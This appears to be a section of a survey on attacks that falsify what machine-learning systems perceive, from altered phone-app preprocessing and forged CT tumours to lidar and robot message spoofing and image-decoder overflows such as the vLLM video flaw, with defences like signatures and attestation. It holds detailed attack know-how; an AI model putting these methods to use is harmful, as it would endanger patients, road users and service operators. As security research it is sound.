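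### Phone apps with altered preprocessing

An attacker can also change the code that prepares a picture for the model. An earlier study compromised 81.56% of 320 apps this way, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and other small devices. The apps used ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made features such as face detection.

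The figure comes from *Beyond the Model* by Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023). They downloaded Android apps from image-related categories on Google Play, kept those that used ML Kit, and tried to insert code into each one automatically.

| Stage | Apps |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from Google Play | 1,046 |
| Used TensorFlow Lite, a framework for running models on phones | 517 |
| Also used ML Kit | 320 |
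| Accepted the inserted code | 261 |
| Effect on detection illustrated | 2 |

The 81.56% success rate means that the researchers managed to insert their code into 261 of 320 apps, not that they measured wrong answers in all 261. The paper's introduction adds that most of a random selection of altered apps stopped working normally, but it does not give the size of the selection or the number of failures.

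The inserted code changed the height, width or rotation that the app passed to ML Kit with each picture. A phone's image sensor may not be the same way up as the scene, so the app has to state how far to turn the picture. If the rotation value is wrong, the face detector receives a sideways or upside-down face. Sang and colleagues show that the inserted code stopped face detection in one app and selfie segmentation, which separates a person from the background, in another. They tested height and width on Google's sample code instead, where larger values slowed detection.

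The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but has to get an altered app onto the victim's phone. The paper assumes he takes the original from the official store, inserts his code, and offers the altered app in another store that checks apps less carefully. People who install the original are unaffected. Many developers scramble the names in their code to make it harder to analyse, but this did not stop the researchers, because fixed values and the names of Android's own functions stayed readable. Strong encryption did stop them, and some altered apps would not install.

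Two examples of a feature that stops working are weak evidence for a subtle attack. A user whose face filter never finds a face will probably delete the app. An attacker who can add code to an app may also have more profitable uses for that access, such as stealing whatever the user types. The study shows that a common library makes this kind of tampering easy to automate, since one set of search rules found the right place in 261 apps. As a next step, the researchers suggest altering the probabilities after inference, which would be closer to what happened on the Wyze camera.

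### What device checks can prevent

With secure boot, a device checks the digital signature on each piece of startup software before running it. This stops an attacker from replacing the firmware with their own. It would not have stopped the Wi-Fi attack, because the vulnerable program was Wyze's own and would have passed the check. A survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise counts secure boot among the defences that are practical for even very small AI devices.

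A manufacturer can also sign the settings files, so that the detector rejects a list of labels or thresholds that somebody has edited. This addresses the Wyze attack more directly. But an attacker with root access can change the detector too, as Tracey and colleagues did to turn on its logging. The signature therefore helps only if the device also protects the program that checks it. The manufacturer also cannot sign in advance every choice for settings that owners may adjust, such as sensitivity, but the detector could at least reject values outside a fixed range.

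Separating programs limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in one of them. The Wyze camera already ran its detector as a separate program, but the injected command had root access, so the separation did not stop it. If the setup code had run under an account with no right to edit the detector's files, the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the thresholds.

A trusted execution environment provides stronger separation because it is a protected area of the processor that the ordinary operating system can't read or change, even if an attacker controls that system. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) proposes a design for home devices in which only this area can decrypt the weights and the pictures. The design does not cover attacks on the hardware. The detector's answer also has to leave the protected area to trigger an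 alert, and an attacker with root access could change it on the way unless the receiving program can verify it.

Such designs have to protect more than the model. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists inputs, preprocessing, model parameters and outputs among the things a phone must protect from tampering. But according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the published defences for on-device models deal with theft of the model. A device that keeps its weights secret could still read its labels from a file that an intruder can edit.

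The simplest check for a phone app is to inspect its own files. *ARAP* (2024), a study of protective code in Android apps, describes how an app can compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the expected value. But anyone who can insert code into the app may also be able to remove the comparison.

Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest move the decision to the app developer's server. As *I-HITL* (2026) explains, Google signs a verdict on whether the app matches the version Google distributed through its store. An app altered in the way Sang and colleagues describe should fail this test. App Attest identifies the genuine app but does not verify the operating system, so the developer has to assume that the owner has not removed the iPhone's built-in restrictions.

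Both services examine the app only when it loads, according to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026). They can miss code that an attacker inserts while the app is running, and an intact app can still receive pictures from a fake camera. They also depend on a server to reject altered apps. A bank's server can refuse a login from an altered app, but a photo app that does all its work on the phone may never contact a server that could reject it.

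## Sensor data altered on its way to the model

An intruder had to take over a Wyze camera to change what it reported. But an attacker who can reach the cable or network between a sensor and a model can sometimes alter the readings in transit without tampering with either device. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Gupta and Passerone (2026) list it as one of eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*.

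### Why a receiver accepts altered data

Readings usually pass over several short links on the way to the model. Inside a camera, wires carry the picture row by row from the image sensor to a processing chip, and the camera then sends the finished frames over a USB cable or a network. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, sends its measurements in small network packets. Hospitals send scans to a central archive over their internal network, and robots pass readings between programs as messages.

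Many of these links check for accidental damage with a checksum, a number calculated from the data. Suppose a row of three pixels has the values 10, 20 and 30, and the checksum is their sum, 60. If interference turns the 20 into a 25, the sum no longer matches the checksum. But an attacker who changes the 20 to 0 can also change the checksum to 40, because calculating it requires no secret.

Authentication adds a secret. The sensor sends each reading x with a code

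c = MAC(k, x)

where k is a key that only the sensor and the receiver know, and MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An attacker without k can't work out the right code for an altered x. A digital signature does the same job with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one that anyone can use to check the result.

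Encryption hides data, but with some older methods an attacker can still alter the encrypted data without being able to read it. Modern protocols therefore normally combine encryption with authentication, which detects such changes.

### Forged tumours in hospital scans

A CT scanner combines X-ray slices into a three-dimensional picture of the body. The scanner's workstation sends the picture to an archive, from which radiologists and diagnostic software retrieve it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker who intercepted the picture along this route could add or remove signs of lung cancer.

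With the hospital's permission, researchers entered a radiology department at night and connected a small computer between a scanner's workstation and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it by radio from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to a web viewer and once to the archive over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic. The researchers were surprised that they could read the second copy too. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

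The forgeries came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models trained against each other. One produces fake images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. A lung scan can contain 157 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, too many for a GAN to process at once. Mirsky and colleagues therefore cut out a cube 32 voxels wide, blanked its centre and had the GAN fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. They trained one GAN on 169 large nodules to fill gaps with tumours, and another on 867 tiny harmless ones to fill gaps with healthy-looking lung. They enlarged both sets 67-fold by adding flipped, shifted and rotated copies. Once the gap was filled, the program put the cube back and added noise to hide the smoothing left by resizing.

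Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, examined 80 scans without knowing about the attack. A screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 also examined them. The table counts wrong diagnoses per patient, with three human readings for each scan.

| Scans in the blind trial | Radiologists wrong | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy, untouched | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
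| 10 with cancer, untouched | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives higher rates for removals, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the software, with no explanation for the difference. Either way, readers who made almost no mistakes on genuine scans were wrong about nearly all the forged ones. The radiologists agreed that a third of the patients with added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

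The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. These percentages are rough because they represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings, with three radiologists each reading five scans of each kind. The warning helped with added tumours, partly because one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It also made the radiologists suspect genuine scans.

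When the researchers used a cruder method, pasting ready-made tumours into ten scans, a radiologist who was looking for fakes caught all ten, although he also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes. Blending the tumours into the surrounding tissue, as the GAN did, therefore made the forgeries more convincing.

The hospital test and the diagnosis trial were separate, and nobody tested the whole route from a patient in the scanner to a radiologist's report. The trial's scans came from a public collection that had also supplied the GAN's training examples. The trial had only three readers, though they agreed closely with one another. The software made the same mistake as the readers, identifying a convincing fake tumour as real.

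Hospitals were poorly protected at the time. A supplier of archive software with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice". Older scanners and databases often couldn't handle encryption, and some staff wrongly assumed that a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it. HHS's *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US health department, presented the study to managers and system administrators that July. In the hospital test, the scanner worked normally and the weakness was in the network behind it, although the briefing describes the software as tampering with scanning equipment.

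All this evidence is from 2018 and 2019, and the most detailed examination covered a single hospital. It is too old and too narrow to settle how well hospitals protect scans in 2025 and 2026.

### Camera frames in a vehicle

A car's driver-assistance computer may receive camera frames over an internal network similar to an office network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that briefly stops the camera, sends prepared frames in its place and then restarts it. The attacker needs access to the network link but no knowledge of the object detector that processes the frames. In a test on a computer connected to a camera, a detector identified the stop sign or red light shown in the false frames. The researchers used this detector to stand in for the car's response, so the test does not show how a car would have behaved.

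Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small Linux computer between a USB camera and the machine running the detector. The computer appeared to the machine as a camera and added a faint pattern to every frame. The researchers calculated this pattern, a type of adversarial example, in advance to disturb the detector on almost any picture, which required full knowledge of the detector's weights.

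The researchers calculated the pattern from one map, then tested it on simulated driving videos, 30 seconds from each of seven maps, including the original. On the original map, the detector reported an average of 346 objects per frame. The pattern also worked on the other six maps, though less strongly, with averages from 25 to 100 objects per frame. On those six, between 0.3% and 11% of the reported objects matched what the detector had found without the pattern. An earlier method produced an average of fewer than four objects per frame on every map.

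Wu and colleagues also tested a version that calculates a new pattern for each frame. It processed about 12 frames a second, faster than the video's 10, but ran on a powerful desktop graphics card rather than the small computer in the cable. The fixed pattern doesn't need such powerful hardware because the device only has to add it to each frame.

Replacing the whole picture would again be easier, but the faint pattern leaves the real road visible to anyone watching the video. However, hundreds of phantom objects in the detector's output would be much easier to notice than one missing object. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes software that removes a chosen kind of object from the detector's output by finding it in each frame and altering only that part of the image. The attacker must already have access to the video stream or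 the device that processes it.

### Lidar measurements

A lidar sends out laser pulses in many directions and records how far away each one hit something, producing a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has compromised a car's lidar through remote access, a malicious update or tampering in the supply chain. The attacker can change the sensor's packets but has no access to the car's main computer and doesn't know where other road users are.

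The packets have a rigid format, and one common model needs about 175 of them for a full turn. A receiver can use this regularity to look for tampering. It can check that

- the number of points lies between a known minimum and maximum, β ≤ N ≤ α;
- packets arrive on time, (y/σ)² ≤ γ, where y is the error in the interval between packets, σ its normal variation and γ a tolerance;
- where the lidar records two echoes of one pulse, the second is not nearer than the first.

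A careful attacker can satisfy all of these checks. Suppose a group of pulses hits a wall 30 metres ahead. If the attacker rewrites the measured distances as 8 metres, a solid object seems to stand in the road. The number of points and the timing of the packets stay the same, so the forged data still have the form of lidar data, which is what the checks test.

In tests on a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo driving software and on recorded driving data, attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety. The car's software combined camera and lidar data but relied on the lidar for the 3D position of objects. Attacks on the lidar alone could lead to emergency braking or collisions.

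*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports a test on a real vehicle in which researchers put malware inside a lidar and activated it remotely with a modulated signal. The false object's points were 1.3 centimetres apart at a distance of 2 metres. Allowing for distance, they were about as dense as the points from real pedestrians nearby, so a filter for unnatural density would not have helped. The vehicle reacted to the false point cloud even though its working cameras captured the real scene. The researchers did not examine its driving software, but the reaction fits the simulated result that such systems rely most on lidar for nearby obstacles.

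Earlier attacks on lidar required someone to aim a laser at a passing car. Duke University's *WARNING*, an article on one of these attacks, points out that a purely digital version could affect many vehicles at once.

### Messages inside a robot

The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is a widely used set of libraries that lets the programs in a robot, called nodes, exchange data. A camera node publishes pictures on a named topic, and any node that needs pictures, such as an object detector, subscribes to that topic. ROS 2, the current generation, delivers these messages using a standard called DDS.

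Without protection, a subscriber accepts any message of the right type on the right topic. A malicious program on the robot, or on a network that can reach its messages, can publish its own pictures alongside the camera's. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, says this unprotected setup is still the usual one but gives no count.

*Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three protections that the security extension, SROS2, adds. Digital signatures verify each node's identity. Access rules limit what each node may do, so the camera node, for example, may publish pictures but not motor commands. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages or replaying them into the network.

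The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues found two flaws in this extension in 2022. One let a node keep its access after an administrator had revoked its certificate, and the other was in discovery, the step by which nodes find each other. In a 2025 demonstration, a tampered copy of the SROS2 tools stole keys while an administrator was creating them, so the thief could then impersonate a legitimate node.

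Other attacks bypass the cryptography. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and does not keep checking that its own components are intact. They exploited this by spying on the encryption library and manipulating the file that lists where the sensitive data are.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attack that works without stolen keys. The attacker runs code in the same environment as the robot's software and changes a reading just before the node publishes it. SROS2 then protects the altered message like any other, and the receiver accepts it as genuine. The attacker must already be able to run code on the robot, which is a much stronger requirement than access to its network.

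### Interference without malicious software

An attacker can also falsify a picture in transit without sending the system any data. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to disturb the wires between a camera's image sensor and its processor. The attack worked on eight commercial cameras from up to 30 centimetres away. A single coloured band across the picture could hide, create or alter an object in up to 98.5% of attempts with object detectors and up to 80.4% with face detectors. An attempt counted as a success if any object changed, whether or not the attacker had chosen it.

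This is physical interference, because the attacker exploits no vulnerability in the software, but the way the software handles errors can spread the damage. On the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that Jiang and colleagues examined closely, the receiver used a checksum to detect damaged rows and discarded them without leaving a gap, so the next row moved up. Rows of blue and green pixels alternate with rows of green and red ones, so after one missing row the software misread the colours of all the following rows.

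*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that disturb the signal even earlier, in the analogue part of the sensor, before the picture becomes digital data. Digital integrity checks do not detect this, because the corrupted values are the first digital version of the image.

### Signatures, freshness and cost

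Authenticated encryption on the hospital network or the car's camera link would have stopped the attacks there, provided the attacker had no key. But it protects data only in transit. A scan may stay in an archive for years, and someone who breaks in can alter it there.

Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature from the scanner the best way to detect tampering, because the signature stays with the file. The standard format for medical images already has a place for one. Some suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. The signature protects the image only if the radiologist's viewing program checks it.

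A valid signature does not show that data are recent. An attacker could replace today's scan with the same patient's healthy scan from three years ago, signature included. The signature has to cover the patient's identity and the date, and the viewer has to compare both with the appointment. For a stream of frames, the sensor can add a counter n and the time T to the calculation:

c = MAC(k, n, T, x)

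The receiver then rejects any frame whose counter has not increased or whose timestamp is too old. The counter alone would not catch an attacker who delays every frame by half a second, during which a car travelling at 54 km/h covers 7.5 metres. Checking the timestamp requires the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree, and if the tolerance is too tight, the receiver will reject genuine frames on a busy network.

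The delay that authentication adds depends mostly on the sensor's processor. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels takes up 921,600 bytes. A processor that authenticates an assumed 500 megabytes a second needs about 2 milliseconds per frame. A cheap chip that manages an assumed 20 megabytes a second needs 46 milliseconds, almost half the time available at ten frames a second. The authentication code adds a negligible amount of data, typically 16 bytes. A lidar turning ten times a second would delay its first measurements by up to a tenth of a second if it waited to authenticate a full turn. Authenticating each packet separately avoids that wait but means calculating about 1,750 codes a second.

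Delay hardly matters for a CT scan. At the faster speed, a scan of 157 million two-byte voxels takes well under a second to process, and the radiologists in the study spent about ten minutes on each scan. A hospital's bigger problems are replacing equipment that can't encrypt or sign scans and giving every scanner a key that staff can renew or revoke.

### When the sensor itself is compromised

A signature proves that data have not changed since the sensor signed them. If malware inside a lidar replaces the true reading x with x′ before signing, the sensor calculates MAC(k, n, T, x′), and the receiver finds a correct code, a new counter and the right time. The attacker doesn't need the key, because the sensor itself calculates the code. Hallyburton and colleagues describe such malware as being inside the usual cryptographic safeguards.

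Freshness checks fail in the same way. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes a compromised surveillance camera that stores uneventful footage and replays it when an intruder appears. If that camera also signed its own video, it could put a new timestamp on the old footage.

| Where the data change | Authenticated link | Signature made in the sensor |
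|---|---|---|
| On the cable or network | Detects it | Detects it |
| In the archive | Misses it | Detects it |
| In a robot's program, before publication | Misses it | Detects it, if the receiver checks the sensor's own signature |
| Inside the sensor, before signing | Misses it | Misses it |
| In the sensor's analogue circuits | Misses it | Misses it |

For the last two rows, the receiver needs evidence from another source, such as a second sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues tested a monitor that checks whether lidar and camera disagree, and it cut the success rate of attacks that invent objects to under 20%. Tracking objects separately with each sensor before combining the results reduced safety-critical incidents to under 5% across all their attacks. These figures come from the same simulations and recordings as the attacks. An attacker who compromised both sensors could make their data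 agree.

The car also has to decide which sensor to rely on. If the lidar shows an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, either braking hard or driving on may cause a collision. Hallyburton told Duke University that stereo cameras were a promising check on lidar, but that nobody had sufficiently validated software for detecting disagreements between the two or deciding how to respond.

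## Bugs in image and video decoders

A hospital can sign the scans its own scanners produce, but a service that accepts pictures from the public can't rely on signatures, because anyone may have made the file. The decoder, which turns the file into pixels, is the first program to read it in any depth. A bug in the decoder can crash the service, change the picture the model receives, or let an attacker run commands before the model has started.

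### Why size fields are dangerous

An uncompressed colour photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels takes up 36 million bytes, three for each pixel. Formats such as JPEG store it in a small fraction of that. To open the file, a decoder first reads the header, a short block that gives the width, height and colour coding. It then reserves enough memory for a picture of that size, expands the compressed data and writes the pixels into that memory.

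The decoder has to reserve memory before it decodes the picture, so it relies on the dimensions in the header. But whoever made the file chose those dimensions, and they may not match the data that follow. Suppose the header gives a height of 100 rows and the data contain 120. If the decoder writes all 120, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A well-written decoder checks that the data will fit before writing them.

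A careless version of this check can fail because of integer overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space used to store it. A 32-bit number can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,536 high has 4,294,967,296 pixels, one more than the largest value, so a program that stores the product in 32 bits gets 0. It may then reserve almost no memory for an enormous picture.

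A false size in a file can also make a program read past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes this flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models. A model file that declared more data than it contained made Ollama read memory that could hold other users' conversations.

### A colour table with no upper limit

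Some bitmap images save space by using a colour table. The file lists up to 256 colours, and each pixel is a number from 0 to 255 that identifies one of them. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for this table, enough for 256 entries of 4 bytes each.

Xiao and colleagues found that OpenCV then copied as many entries into the table as the file's header specified, without checking that the number was 256 or less. A file that specified 1,000 entries would make OpenCV copy 4,000 bytes into a space for 1,024, and the extra 2,976 would overwrite other data.

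The researchers found a way to use the overflow to write to memory locations of their choice. This let them open the remote command line described in the first section by giving a crafted picture to a sample classifier for the Caffe framework. The attack did not involve the classifier's model.

The same bitmap reader had a second flaw in how it used the image's height. Bitmaps often store their rows from bottom to top, so OpenCV started writing at the last row and calculated that row's position from the height. A crafted file could push the starting point outside the picture's memory. OpenCV's developers limited the width, height and total number of pixels. The new code also multiplies width by height in 64 bits, which avoids the integer overflow described above.

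### Fifteen CVE numbers

Xiao and colleagues examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three of the main frameworks in 2017, along with the packages their sample applications used. They found several dozen flaws, mostly by fuzzing, and 15 of them received CVE numbers.

| Package | Framework that used it | CVE numbers | Threats listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Caffe, Torch | 11 | 7 crashes, 2 denials of service, 1 heap overflow, 1 integer overflow |
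| Jasper, an image library | Caffe | 1 | Heap overflow |
| OpenEXR, an image library | Caffe | 1 | Crash |
| NumPy, a numerical library | TensorFlow | 1 | Denial of service |
| wave.py, which reads sound files | TensorFlow | 1 | Denial of service |

The heap is the area of memory where a program reserves buffers while it runs, so a heap overflow is a write past the end of one of those buffers.

All 15 flaws are in the packages, not in the frameworks' own code. Torch is on the list only because the researchers chose a version combined with OpenCV, since the standard version could open few image formats. The results therefore show that an application's exposure depended heavily on which media libraries came with it, and they provide little evidence about which framework was safest.

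### Changing the answer through a decoder

Xiao and colleagues carried out the takeover. They also proposed overwriting the classification result or skipping the model, but did not carry out either attack. They identified the height flaw as one that could let an attacker overwrite a result.

Overwriting the result is hard because the decoder runs before the model. If a crafted picture changes the score for "person" in memory during decoding, the model later overwrites it with a new score. The attacker would need to overwrite data that the program doesn't recalculate for each picture, such as the alert threshold, the list of labels or the result for an earlier picture, and would need to know where that data was in memory.

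An attacker could avoid the timing problem by making the program skip the model. By opening a command line, the researchers showed that they could redirect the classifier to instructions of their choice, so they should also be able to make it jump past the model. The program would then have to return a believable answer and keep running, which takes more care than opening a command line.

### Turning a missed face into a crash

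Stevens and colleagues produced a wrong answer without overwriting the result. Fuzzers detect crashes, but a face detector that misses a face keeps running normally, so they changed the program under test to crash when it gave a wrong answer. They call this method steered fuzzing.

They started with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which OpenCV's sample program detected a face, and made two changes to that program:

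- If OpenCV crashed while opening a picture, the program now exited normally, so the fuzzer ignored that picture.
- If the detection step found no face, the program now crashed on purpose.

They then ran an ordinary fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, which altered the photograph repeatedly and saved any version that crashed the program. The fuzzer needed no information about faces. Each crash meant that OpenCV had opened the picture but failed to find the face.

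After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG that displayed the face clearly in Google Photos but rendered incorrectly in OpenCV. The method produced such images in all five trials. Resizing and transparency can also make a model receive a different picture from the one people see, but here the cause was a bug in OpenCV's rendering.

The face detector received a damaged picture and found no face, which may have been the right answer for those pixels. In the notation of the first section, the error was in *decode*, not in *f*. The same file would therefore probably hide the face from any other model that used that version of OpenCV, but would not affect a model whose decoder rendered it correctly.

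Steered fuzzing suits decoders well because a decoder has many separate code paths for different features of a file format, and a fuzzer guided by code coverage can explore them. The attacker must be able to modify the program, which is easy with open-source software such as OpenCV. The evidence for the face attack comes from five trials on one detector. An attacker would also have to submit a file, since a person standing in front of a camera doesn't control the bytes of the JPEG.

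### Other people's data in Malheur

The researchers also used steered fuzzing on Malheur, the tool that sorts reports on malicious software into families. Malheur turns each report into a row of numbers and groups reports with similar rows. It accepts reports in compressed archives and unpacks them with a library called libarchive.

At one point in its code, Malheur wrote to a position in memory that depended on the input, without checking that the position was inside the intended buffer. Stevens and colleagues added a test that crashed the program when such a write landed in the table of rows. The fuzzer could then search for archives that damaged the table, just as it had searched for pictures that hid the face.

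The damage extends to reports that other people submitted, so the writer of a malicious program could use it to hide that program among unrelated files, or to waste analysts' time by filling the results with false groups. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also control how far the results shift by using more checks of the same kind.

Even with address randomisation switched off, the demonstration's success varied between operating systems and types of processor. The researchers proposed combining it with a bug that leaks an address, but did not build this version. Malheur's developer fixed the table bug on 6 March 2016, and libarchive's developers fixed a related flaw in their library on 1 May.

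### Bugs that maintainers left alone

The table lists the study's seven bugs, including those that received no CVE number because they only corrupted results.

| Software | Fault | Effect | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Heap corruption | Code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption | Crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Valid JPEG rendered incorrectly | Missed face | None |
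| libarchive | Heap corruption | Code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Writes into the table of rows | Wrong groups | None |
| Malheur | Lost precision in a calculation | No wrong groups found | None |
| scikit-learn, a machine-learning library | Lost precision in stored numbers | Wrong predictions | None |

The fault in Malheur's table was memory corruption, like the three faults that received CVE numbers. It let an attacker control the data but not run code. The developer fixed it, but it did not receive a CVE number.

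Maintainers who refused to fix wrong-output bugs had some reason. OpenCV's developers designed it for speed, and extra checks on every file would slow it down for users whose files are all valid. They could also argue that applications should reject bad files before passing them on. Stevens and colleagues ask whether OpenCV should give up performance for these checks, and whether Malheur's developers should have to worry about libarchive. If each project's developers expect another project to check the files, the files may go unchecked.

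The two research groups also describe OpenCV's response differently. Stevens and colleagues report that the maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities by January 2016 and promised to deal with them in later releases. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed any of the other group's findings.

### Filtering files before decoding

An application can test a file before giving it to the decoder. Stevens and colleagues tried this by opening each picture in the Python Imaging Library first and rejecting it if that produced an error. Of the 3,197 pictures they had found that crashed OpenCV, only 7 got past the filter. The paper gives this as 0.0022%, but 7 out of 3,197 is 0.22%. The photo service Flickr, which rendered pictures with its own software, let 6 through.

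The filter works well against accidental damage but less well against an attacker, who needs only one working file and can test files against PIL before submitting one of the seven. The filter also did not catch the picture with the missing face, because that file was a valid JPEG and PIL opened it without an error.

The filter is also a decoder and has its own bugs. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that Pillow, PIL's modern successor, has fixed flaws in its handling of JPEG and two other formats. Some of those flaws let an attacker run commands with a crafted picture. An application that opened every upload in Pillow as a precaution would have exposed itself to them.

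A filter can also fail because it doesn't recognise a format. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the security company broke into OpenAI's public help forum on 25 July 2026 with a crafted picture in HEIF, a format common on phones. According to TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026), the forum's usual image checker did not recognise HEIF, so the forum software passed the file to the conversion program ImageMagick. ImageMagick used the library libheif, which contained a heap overflow.

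The libheif developers had fixed this overflow the year before without labelling it a security problem, and the forum still ran an older version. From the forum, Hacktron used a second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, to take over employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming assistant. Through one of these accounts, the researchers proposed a harmless change in OpenAI's internal code repository, but they did not alter any model's answers.

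OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report. Hacktron had used Anthropic's Claude models to find the bug and build the exploit. TechRadar reports that the work cost a team of three under $3,000, so this kind of search no longer requires a large budget. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* claims that similar flaws gave access to services including Slack and GitHub Enterprise.

ITmedia's *画像を処理するだけで侵入される？*, a Japanese article on the case, lists the recommended defences as updating libheif, switching off HEIF where nobody needs it, and isolating the software that processes images. Switching off unneeded formats is the most useful filter here because it removes a decoder that an attacker could reach, whereas opening the file in another library adds one. The application has to identify the format from the file's contents and reject any it doesn't allow, but this doesn't protect against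 bugs in the decoders for the formats it does allow.

### An error message and a video in vLLM

vLLM is a widely used server for running large language models. In February 2026, nine years after the OpenCV studies, its developers disclosed that an attacker could use a video to take over the software. Some of the models it runs answer questions about pictures and videos, so the server has to decode files that users send. The attack, catalogued as CVE-2026-22778, combined two flaws.

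The first let a user obtain a memory address by sending an invalid image. PIL's error message included the address of an object, and vLLM sent the message back to the user. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, estimates that the address reduced the guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from 4 billion to about 8. At one guess a second, 4 billion guesses would take about 127 years. A wrong guess may also crash the server, so the operator would probably notice long before then.

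The Malheur attack had no such leak. In vLLM, the leaked address came from PIL, which Stevens and colleagues had used as a filter.

The second flaw was in a decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also store the frames of a video. vLLM opened videos with OpenCV, which used a bundled copy of the media library FFmpeg. A decoder often separates a picture into one plane for brightness and two for colour. The colour planes can be half as wide and half as high because people see less detail in colour. For a picture of width W and height H, the brightness plane then has W × H values and each colour plane has a quarter as many.

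OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that a file could make the decoder write the brightness plane into the memory reserved for a colour plane. With one byte per value, the overflow is

W × H − (W/2) × (H/2) = ¾ × W × H

For a frame of 640 × 480 pixels, the decoder would write 307,200 bytes into a buffer that holds 76,800. With the leaked address, an attacker could use the 230,400 bytes that don't fit to run commands on the server.

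OpenCV's bitmap reader had accepted a false number. The JPEG2000 overflow could happen even when the width and height were correct, because the decoder wrote the right amount of data to the wrong buffer. Limits on picture size, like the ones OpenCV added in 2017, would not stop this. The decoder has to check that each write fits in the buffer it is writing to.

The decoder flaw had been public since 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM disclosure, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), which lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* confirms that the vLLM attack depends on this flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) marks the fix as too intrusive to apply to several older releases of the operating system. Even on a system with a repaired FFmpeg, OpenCV would have kept using its own bundled copy until somebody updated that as well.

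### Who was exposed

The attack worked on vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), it affected only servers that ran a video model. A default installation did not require an access key, so anyone who could reach the server could attack it. Requiring a key did not fully prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the video before checking the key.

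The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and Red Hat had to update its own AI server products. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* supports its headline with vLLM's download count, which exceeds 3 million a month. The number of vulnerable servers is unknown, and downloads are a poor measure of it because one automated system may download the same package many times a day and most language models don't process video.

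Published records show no confirmed attacks that used the flaw. MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the official CVE record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation, but it dates from 3 February, the day after disclosure. Orca Security also found no confirmed reports of attacks at about that time. In October, *vLLM 0.8.3*, an entry in a commercial scanner's database, still listed the flaw as absent from CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

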